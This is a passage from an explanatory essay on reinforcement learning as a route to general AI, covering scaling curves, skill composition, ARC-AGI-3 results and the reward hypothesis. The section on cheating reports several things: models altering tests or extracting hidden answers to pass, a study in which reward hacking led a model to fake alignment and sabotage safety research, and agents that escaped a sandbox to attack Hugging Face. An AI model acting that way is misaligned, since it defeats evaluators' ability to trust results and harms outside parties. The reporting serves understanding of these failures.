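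Another objection is that the training runs were short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change their result, since the longest run in their table lasted 450 steps, while R1-Zero's lasted about 10,000. Researchers at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt, however many it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, such as on unfamiliar logic puzzles. However, the starting model was already a distilled version of R1, so the experiment shows what longer training can add to a reasoning model, not to a base model.

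The distinction between ability and reliability is also less clear for long problems. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Raising the success rate to 95% per step lets it solve the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would almost never have solved the whole problem. Most of the problems in the dispute are short enough for a base model to solve by luck or repeated attempts, which favors the view that training adds little.

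A base model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful if a program can test all 256 answers, as with software, but a doctor who asks for a diagnosis cannot test them that way. R1's reliability is a gain under the performance definition of general intelligence, which is based on what a system can be expected to achieve, even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right. Their result mostly concerns whether a language model could keep discovering new methods by itself, as AlphaZero did.

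### Teaching new combinations of skills

Synthetic tasks allow a cleaner test because researchers can control which skills a model has before training. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two skills it already has. Such combinations are only modestly novel, but people often reason by applying familiar steps in a new order.

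Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 2, 3, 5 and 7 to make 10 as (2 + 3) × (7 − 5) or as 2 × (3 + (7 − 5)). The first expression divides the work evenly between two halves, while the second nests each step inside the next. Reinforcement learning taught models to reuse parts of solutions, and they could then handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. They mastered balanced expressions first and remained unreliable on those nested to the right, like the second example.

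Other experiments found much less. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models trained on pairs of mathematical skills, but never on problems that required both. They often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem combined the two. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

The difference may lie in whether the training includes combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a method that joins two ordinary problems so that the answer to the first becomes an input to the second. Compared with the same kind of training on single problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems, which the models had not practised, from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. Consistent with this, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement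 Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

Even training on combined problems does not always help. *Select and Improve* (2026) tests chains of small problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For example, a simple chain modulo 7 might be to calculate 3 × 4 + 2, which gives 0, and then use that result to solve 2x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 3. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Models that had first seen worked examples of two-part chains improved substantially, but those that knew the individual operations and had seen no chains did not improve at all. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

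One possible explanation is the way GRPO calculates advantages. A model that has never seen a chain may get every attempt wrong, so all the rewards are zero and no answer has an advantage. If the model succeeds even occasionally, training has correct answers to reinforce. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove a related result, that a model can learn a combination efficiently from final-answer rewards if getting an intermediate step right clearly improves its chance of a correct answer. Otherwise, training may settle on an inferior method, and in some cases the quality of the base model determines the outcome.

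These experiments show that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities to longer and differently arranged problems, rather than only repeating the base model's most common solutions. But it needs some initial success to build on, and there is little sign of it producing a strategy from scratch. The results therefore support neither side's strongest claim. They also may not hold for much larger systems, because the tasks are artificial and the models fairly small.

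### Tasks without an automatic check

A general system would also have to give advice, write essays and make judgments that no program can mark. Comparing R1-Zero with its base model gives the best evidence on whether training with checkable answers helps with such tasks, because R1's later stages included direct training on general requests. R1-Zero did better than the base model on several tests unlike its training problems. Scores rose from 20.1% to 30.3% on short factual questions and from 82.7% to 93.1% on a Chinese test of working out what pronouns refer to. But the score for following explicit instructions, such as keeping a summary under four sentences, fell from 58.6% to 46.6%.

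All of these tests have checkable answers, whereas AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to judge replies to general requests. R1-Zero scored 24.7% on it, far below V3's 70.0%. DeepSeek gives no AlpacaEval score for the base model, so R1-Zero may still have improved on that model. But the gap with V3 shows that practice on mathematics and code cannot replace training on general requests.

R1 outscored V3 in every subject of a difficult multiple-choice exam. It gained more in law, where it scored 66.7% to V3's 55.1%, than in mathematics. The DeepSeek team was surprised that long reasoning also helped in the humanities and social sciences on an easier exam, and suggested that the model might understand the questions better. This looks like transfer, but R1 had been through several kinds of training by then, and a multiple-choice law question is much easier to mark than a written legal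 opinion.

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) isolates transfer better. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on simple, rule-generated questions that required linking several facts, then tested them on questions about the real world. Models of several families and sizes improved on the real-world questions. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same rule-generated questions improved performance only on those questions. So reinforcement learning taught a skill that carried over to very different content, though the real-world questions still had definite answers.

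Developers have mostly dealt with the problem by finding substitutes for an exact check. *Golden Goose* (2026) notes that developers typically discard tasks such as medical diagnosis and open-ended proofs, and proposes converting ordinary internet text into questions that a program can mark. Others keep the open-ended task and score the answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026) cites medical and scientific examples of this approach.

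With a rubric, someone or something has to judge whether an answer meets it, a difficulty that verifiable rewards avoid. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a researcher calls human preferences an imperfect target for reward-based training because they are subjective. DeepSeek found that a language model could mark short answers reliably when given the correct answer for comparison, but that this worked less well for long pieces of writing. As an example of the danger, DeepSeek's helpfulness reward kept rising during one training run while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

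## Reinforcement learning in the frontier models of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek published the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, but the makers of the strongest models have disclosed much less about theirs. Outsiders have to estimate how much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, using scattered remarks about compute, some recently released pretraining measurements and experiments on smaller models. The progress has been large, though some measurements of it are hard to interpret because the models cheated.

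### What developers have disclosed

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on a mathematics contest rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, but the compute axis had no numbers. In April 2025, OpenAI said it had increased training compute by another factor of ten for o3, again without giving a starting figure. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, reported after o3's release that developers generally used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with that report. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 processor-hours, about 4% of the 2.7 million reported for pretraining the base model.

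Some companies may have closed the gap quickly. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, though it gave no hours or costs. Scale AI supplies training data and practice environments to developers. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager there said that over half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. But this is a share of Scale's projects, not of developers' compute, and Scale has a financial interest in the trend because it sells the service.

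There are no public figures for how much reinforcement learning went into the leading models of 2026, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed or how much compute each used. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* described reasoning models as "at the core of AI capability improvements for the last two years". That is probably right, but a reasoning model can differ from its predecessor in its pretraining and in how long it works on each answer, as well as in its reinforcement learning.

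### Clues from pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements that help separate the effect of pretraining from that of the rest of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4 was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely options, and a model at 0.76 as if it were choosing between 2.1.

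Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the shift to reasoning models and from *post-training*, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training, so this is the best public evidence that it contributed a great deal to progress in those years. Pretraining improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onward, so the gains of 2026 have at least two major causes.

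The evidence has weaknesses. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the scores may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Pachocki gives most of the credit to pretraining, which he says creates a model's abilities. He sees reinforcement learning as one of several ways to draw them out. This is close to Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. But he doesn't compare versions of that model with different amounts of reinforcement learning,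 and Mowshowitz objects that many things improve at the same time as perplexity. Pachocki also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

The division between pretraining and reinforcement learning may be partly artificial. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models* reported in 2025 that Pachocki questioned whether they should count as separate stages at all. If a better base model finds more correct solutions, reinforcement learning has more to reinforce, and neither stage could have produced the result alone. Their effects would then be closer to multiplying than adding, so the gain could not be cleanly divided between them.

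### An S-shaped curve

Developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more pretraining. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make reinforcement learning equally predictable, with experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor time. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes as

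r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where r is the average reward after an amount of compute C, and r₀ is the reward before training. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model initially solves 30% of problems, its ceiling is 70%, C_mid is 10,000 processor-hours and B is 1. It solves about 34% after 1,000 processor-hours, 50% after 10,000, about 66% after 100,000 and just under 70% after a million. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours adds 16 percentage points, but the next tenfold increase adds only about 3.

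The equation separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only get the model there sooner. A method that looks better in a short run may have a lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues combined the best-performing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 processor-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half closely followed the prediction. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest, which was not part of the training, also rose consistently.

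This was about as many processor-hours as R1-Zero's training, though a newer chip can do far more computation in an hour. It was therefore a substantial test for research outside the largest companies' products. But a prediction that holds when compute doubles might fail when it increases a hundredfold.

Model size had the greatest effect. A larger model with 16 experts needed only one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match the 8-billion-weight model, and then overtook it. Longer answers and more answers per update also raised the performance ceiling, but slowed early improvement. The effect of size supports Pachocki's emphasis on the base model, since the same training recipe produces better results with a stronger base model.

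Accuracy on a fixed set of problems has to level off eventually, because no model can get more than 100% of them right. The ceiling in the equation is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Developers can add harder problems or new kinds of task, and performance on those would follow a new curve. Nobody has published a similar fit for general ability, which would be far more informative.

### One reward for a long attempt

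Ord is more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He compared how much OpenAI's reasoning models improve with more reinforcement learning and with more *inference* compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question after training. He estimated that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning brings the same gain as 100 times as much inference compute.

Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started with so little of it. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning $1 million, multiplying the reinforcement learning by 100 raises the total from $101 million to $200 million. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total to $10.1 billion, about 50 times as much. Ord estimates that the gain from this second increase is only equivalent to using ten times as much inference. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are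 Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he argues that reinforcement learning has helped mainly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, which users have to pay for every time they ask a question.

Part of the inefficiency comes from how little feedback each attempt provides. In pretraining, every token of the text corrects the model's prediction. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets one result for a whole answer. The average information in that result, measured in bits, is

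H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the answer is correct. The result carries 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10% and 0.08 bits when it is 1%, because a failure that was nearly certain tells the training program almost nothing.

R1 averages 8,793 tokens per contest problem, so even a full bit of information per answer comes to only about 0.0001 bits per token. For pretraining, GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 is equivalent to about 1.3 bits per token, more than 11,000 times as much. An agent that works through a million tokens before it gets a result would learn at most a millionth of a bit per token. These figures are rough, since GPT-4's score comes from computer code, and ordinary prose is usually harder to predict. They are still consistent with Ord's estimate in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning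 provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining.

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, made a similar complaint on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. A model may work on a problem for minutes, he said, and training then uses a single final reward to adjust everything it did, including the mistaken steps. He thinks people learn differently, by going back over their work and deciding which parts helped.

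Some bits, however, are more useful than others. Most of the information in pretraining text concerns details such as an author's choice of synonym, whereas a reward indicates whether the model succeeded. If a base model already knows 1,000 ways to approach a problem, about 10 bits are enough to identify the best one. Reinforcement learning could therefore have a large effect with little information when it selects among abilities the model already has, but it would take far too long to teach a new body of facts.

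The low information rate also does not by itself explain the poor scaling that Ord reports. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to make the same progress, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply on a logarithmic chart. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency gets worse during training. This can happen when answers grow longer, because each result then covers more tokens, but the size of this effect is uncertain.

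Developers can also provide more detailed feedback. A result showing that a program failed 3 of 20 tests gives the model more to learn from than a single verdict of "wrong". Similarly, DreamerV3 received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to its diamond. However, a model rewarded for intermediate steps may learn to collect those rewards without finishing the task.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes Ord's economics, arguing that expensive reasoning may not stay expensive because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. It also calls the data on reinforcement learning scaling thin, which is fair, because Ord had to rely on the few charts OpenAI has published. More recently, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. This is OpenAI's description of its own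 product, but it suggests that improvement does not always require longer answers.

### ARC-AGI-3

Frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose sharply in 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, the best frontier model scored 0.50% around the benchmark's launch in March. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's summer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

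The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is the fairer measure of progress, because the model scored 99.9% with features that OpenAI designed for it.

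The harness had already made a clear difference to Sol's results. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any new training. Some of this gain may still depend indirectly on reinforcement learning, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the official harness removes it.

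The scoring penalizes unnecessary actions, so although people can solve all of the games, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public set. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

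Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems might solve the games but need much more exploration than people. Astra's result is strong evidence against that expectation and the best sign so far that a system can learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience, as Chollet's definition requires. But the test counts only exploration after a game begins. OpenAI has not disclosed how many other games and puzzles Astra practised on, so its total experience could be enormous. ARC Prize also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

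These scores cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Comparing Sol with Astra on the Standard harness holds the harness roughly constant, but the two models differ in pretraining and alignment work as well as reinforcement learning. Researchers would need an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or varies one ingredient and leaves the others alone. For example, OpenAI could train copies of Astra's base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and run them on the same games. No developer has published such a test for a leading model of 2026.

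### Cheating and the time horizon

Reward hacking is a likely by-product of this kind of training. Suppose a model has to repair a program and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass. It can fix the fault or alter the tests so that they always pass, and an automatic check based only on the test results rewards both equally. The danger is greatest on hard problems, where honest attempts usually fail. A cheat may then be the only success in its group of attempts, and GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, reinforces a lone success most strongly.

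Cheating also makes the resulting models harder to evaluate. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

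| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is ideal. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding it left METR without data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust, and relied partly on other test results to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so reinforcement learning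 may not be the only cause.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update drawing on records of the company's own research, estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The improvement is fast, but a 46% success rate puts the agents' 50% time horizon on this work at around two to four hours or slightly less, well below METR's lowest estimate for Sol. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, and real research is often messier than a clearly specified test.

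The agents' success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, Karpathy has proposed that AI advances fastest on tasks with results that are easy to verify. This explains the rapid progress in mathematics quite well, but it doesn't obviously explain the agents' results, since software is usually easier to test than a judgment about whether a training run is going well.

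Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. Anthropic's researchers studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a test program exit early and report success. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and try to sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to do so. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but problems remained when it acted as an agent.

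Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks removed most of the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer learning to associate cheating with being a system that breaks rules. Blocking the cheats and using more varied safety training also helped. Because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the cheating methods, the study shows that the effect can happen but not how often it happens in normal development.

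In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure, in which its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), summarizing METR's investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents could coordinate an attack but did not reliably stay within their assigned task. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). It later built a test based on the incident and reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.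 But OpenAI abandoned the release of Astra's planned successor after it did worse on safety tests, according to Exame, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

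## Silver and Sutton's proposal that AI should learn from experience

The leading models of 2026 use reinforcement learning to improve a network that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AI should instead learn mainly by acting and observing the results. In two papers, one written with two colleagues, they argue that reinforcement learning could be enough to reach general intelligence.

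### A simple reward in a rich world

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that pursues a simple reward in a complicated world. The agent needs many different abilities to earn a lot of that reward. They argue that if it keeps learning by trial and error, it will eventually acquire whatever abilities it repeatedly needs. They conclude that in a world as rich as ours, those abilities would amount to general intelligence.

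Their main example is a squirrel that tries to minimise its hunger. To do this, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. It doesn't need a separate goal for memory or social intelligence. The reward need not be sensible. An agent paid one point for each round pebble it collects might start by searching beaches, then learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company to collect them.

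Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will appear when the reward is for something else. Claiming only that some reward exists for each ability would be trivial, because any behavior can be rewarded directly, for instance by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. They treat generalization in the same way. A fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day, so it has to apply old experience to new situations to keep eating. This is a reason to train one agent in one large world, rather than a separate network for each game, as was done with AlphaZero.

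They also consider whether other kinds of learning could be enough. Learning to predict what will happen next is not sufficient for choosing actions. An agent can learn how to act by imitation, but it is then mostly limited to what its examples contain. For example, even a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

The first part of the argument is that rich worlds demand many abilities, which could be true even if no machine ever learned them. The claim about AGI also depends on the conjecture that powerful learners will acquire these abilities in practice. If they do, Silver and colleagues write, reinforcement learning offers "a complete pathway towards the implementation of artificial general intelligence".

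### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply the argument to current AI. They think that high-quality human data is running out, and that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from it. They expect agents of the next era to differ from chatbots in four ways:

- **Streams:** An agent would keep learning for months or years. A language tutor, for example, could adjust its methods as a student progressed, even if a given lesson brought no immediate benefit.
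- **Actions:** It would operate computers, sensors and laboratory equipment, as well as exchanging text with people.
- **Rewards:** These would come from measured consequences. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but the agent would learn more from whether people enjoyed the cake.
- **Planning:** The agent would predict what its own actions would do to the world, and might reason in a form quite unlike human language.

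The change in rewards matters most for Silver and Sutton's claim that agents can surpass people. If an expert scores each idea before anyone tries it, the agent cannot learn a strategy that the expert wrongly dismisses. Imitating human reasoning limits an agent in the same way. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people abandoned such explanations by testing them against the world.

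Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for writing formal proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton call it the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems in the 2024 contest, including the hardest, and that a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs reached a silver-medal score, though they took days, while the human contestants had nine hours.

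AlphaProof is good evidence that an agent with a reliable reward can learn far beyond its human examples, but it provides little evidence for the other parts of the proposal. Its proof checker is exact and failed attempts waste only computation, whereas a tutor may wait months to find out whether a lesson worked. AlphaProof also needed human proofs to get started, just as DeepSeek-R1 needed human text.

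The claim that human data is nearly exhausted looks weaker than it did in 2025. OpenAI's published measurements show pretraining improving again in 2026, and the company's recent mathematical results came from models that combine pretraining with reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton were right that experience would become more important, but so far it has supplemented human data rather than replaced it.

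### The reward hypothesis

Both papers assume that a reward can represent what an agent is supposed to achieve. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* makes this general. It holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. For a policy π, the quantity to maximise is

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E means the average over everything that chance might bring. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late is worth 8.1.

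Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. They prove that a reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

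1. **Completeness:** For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity:** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. **Continuity:** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
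5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** Adding the same event to the start of two histories can shrink the difference in their value but never reverse it.

The first four are the standard conditions for rational choice in economics. They guarantee a reward of some kind, since the designer can set each step's reward to the change in the value of the agent's whole history. But calculating that reward may require a record of everything that has happened. The fifth condition guarantees a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues allow the discount to vary with the latest observation and action as well.

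### A goal that a Markov reward cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple goals that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another involves a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each. Its owner wants it to press different colors in the two rooms, but does not care which color it presses in which room.

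Suppose the reward depends only on the current room and button. For "red in room 1, green in room 2" to beat "red in both", green must have a higher reward than red in room 2. For "green in room 1, red in room 2" to beat "green in both", red must have a higher reward than green in room 2. These requirements contradict each other, so no such reward can satisfy both.

The problem disappears if the robot's observation includes the last button it pressed. The owner can then give it one point whenever the new color differs from the last. Bowling and colleagues attribute the original failure to a violation of their fifth condition, because pressing red in the first room reverses which button is better in the second.

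Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial worlds. In nearly every setting, they found at least some tasks that no Markov reward could express. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for a general agent because its designer may not know which world it will face.

These results weaken the 2021 argument less than they might seem to, because it requires only one reward that is hard enough to earn, not a reward for every goal, and a count of pebbles is easy to express as a reward. The limits matter more to people who want the finished agent to do something specific.

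### Possible and feasible learners

An ideal learner would acquire every ability that earned it more reward, but a real one might need more experience than it could ever get. A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that its defenders repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The hypothesis is vague because Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds at maximising reward, perhaps using algorithms nobody has discovered yet, so if a learner failed to become intelligent, they could always say the learner was not good enough.

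The pebble collector would earn points immediately by picking up pebbles by hand, while founding a company would first take thousands of steps that earned none. An agent learning by trial and error might therefore keep picking up pebbles and never found the company. DreamerV3 overcame a much smaller version of this problem in Minecraft with the help of intermediate rewards.

Silver and colleagues say they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They argue that an agent can learn more from a sparse reward by predicting future rewards, building a model of the world and watching other agents. They add that simplifying the problem may only postpone difficulties that any general intelligence has to face.

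Watching others could help an agent a great deal, and Silver and colleagues include teachers and libraries among the things it may learn from. If reading a library counts as experience, pretraining on human text looks like a fast way to gain it, and the proposal is less opposed to language models than it first appears. The remaining disagreement is about whether the system should keep learning from its own actions after pretraining.

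### Several goals and one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward can produce knowledge, imitation and even a basic use of language. They object to combining all of an agent's objectives into one number, and would score each objective separately.

For example, a taxi has to be both fast and safe. One driving plan scores 10 in total for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 10, and a balanced plan scores 4 on both. If the reward is a weighted average with weight w on speed, the plans get 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always gets at least 5, so no weight makes the taxi choose the balanced plan, even if every passenger would prefer it. The designer could favor the balanced plan by scoring each plan on the lower of its two totals, but the reward at each step would then depend on the totals so far and would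 again require memory.

Separate scores also make it easier to change goals. If passengers start to care more about safety, an agent that has already been learning about safety can adapt almost immediately, while one trained only on the combined score has to relearn. Vamplew and colleagues add that animals seem to work this way, with separate systems in the body for pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours.

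*Reward is enough* anticipates this objection. Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case, which they say a solution to the general problem will cover. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case, since it is just a list of scores with one entry. A proof in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) partly supports them. It shows that some set of several Markov rewards can always pick out the acceptable policies if the policies involve no randomness, which would include the case of the two-button robot.

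Bowling and colleagues answer that the extra flexibility always comes from breaking one of their conditions. Putting safety absolutely first, for example, breaks continuity, because no gain in speed could make up for the slightest added risk. Few people want that, since driving always carries some risk and such a taxi would never drive at all.

Limits on average risk are harder to dismiss. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its accident risk below 1%. Plan A has a risk of 0.8%, while plan B earns more but has a risk of 1.5%, so the company chooses A. Now suppose that, under either plan, a coin flip decides whether the taxi stays parked. The risks fall to 0.4% and 0.75%, so both plans are allowed and the company chooses B. This breaks the independence condition, because adding the same gamble to both plans reverses the preference. Yet engineers and regulators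 often set limits like this, and it would be odd to say that they have no coherent goal.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the hypothesis more completely. He traces it to behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained behavior by rewards and punishments, and to the self-interested "economic man" of economics. Silver and colleagues acknowledge the link with behaviorism but point out that their agents can build and use an internal state, such as a memory or a model of the world.

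### Evolution and dopamine

Evolution seems to be the best evidence for the hypothesis. It favored whatever helped organisms reproduce, and in a rich enough world this led to human intelligence. But the process took billions of years and an immense number of organisms, and most lineages never developed anything like human intelligence. An estimate of what learning from experience requires leaves all of this out if it starts at birth.

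Silver and colleagues accept that a newborn gazelle must be ready to flee from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They say that evolution explains a baby's brain, and that learning from reward helps explain how it develops into an adult's. They expect designers to give machines their starting knowledge, without having to rely on random mutation as evolution does. This is a fair reply, but it means that reward is enough only for a learner that somebody has already equipped well. It is an open question how well equipped the learner must be, and pretraining may turn out to be the most efficient way to equip it.

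Neuroscience offers more direct evidence about learning within a lifetime. Sutton's *temporal-difference learning* adjusts predictions of future reward whenever they turn out wrong. The error at each moment is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

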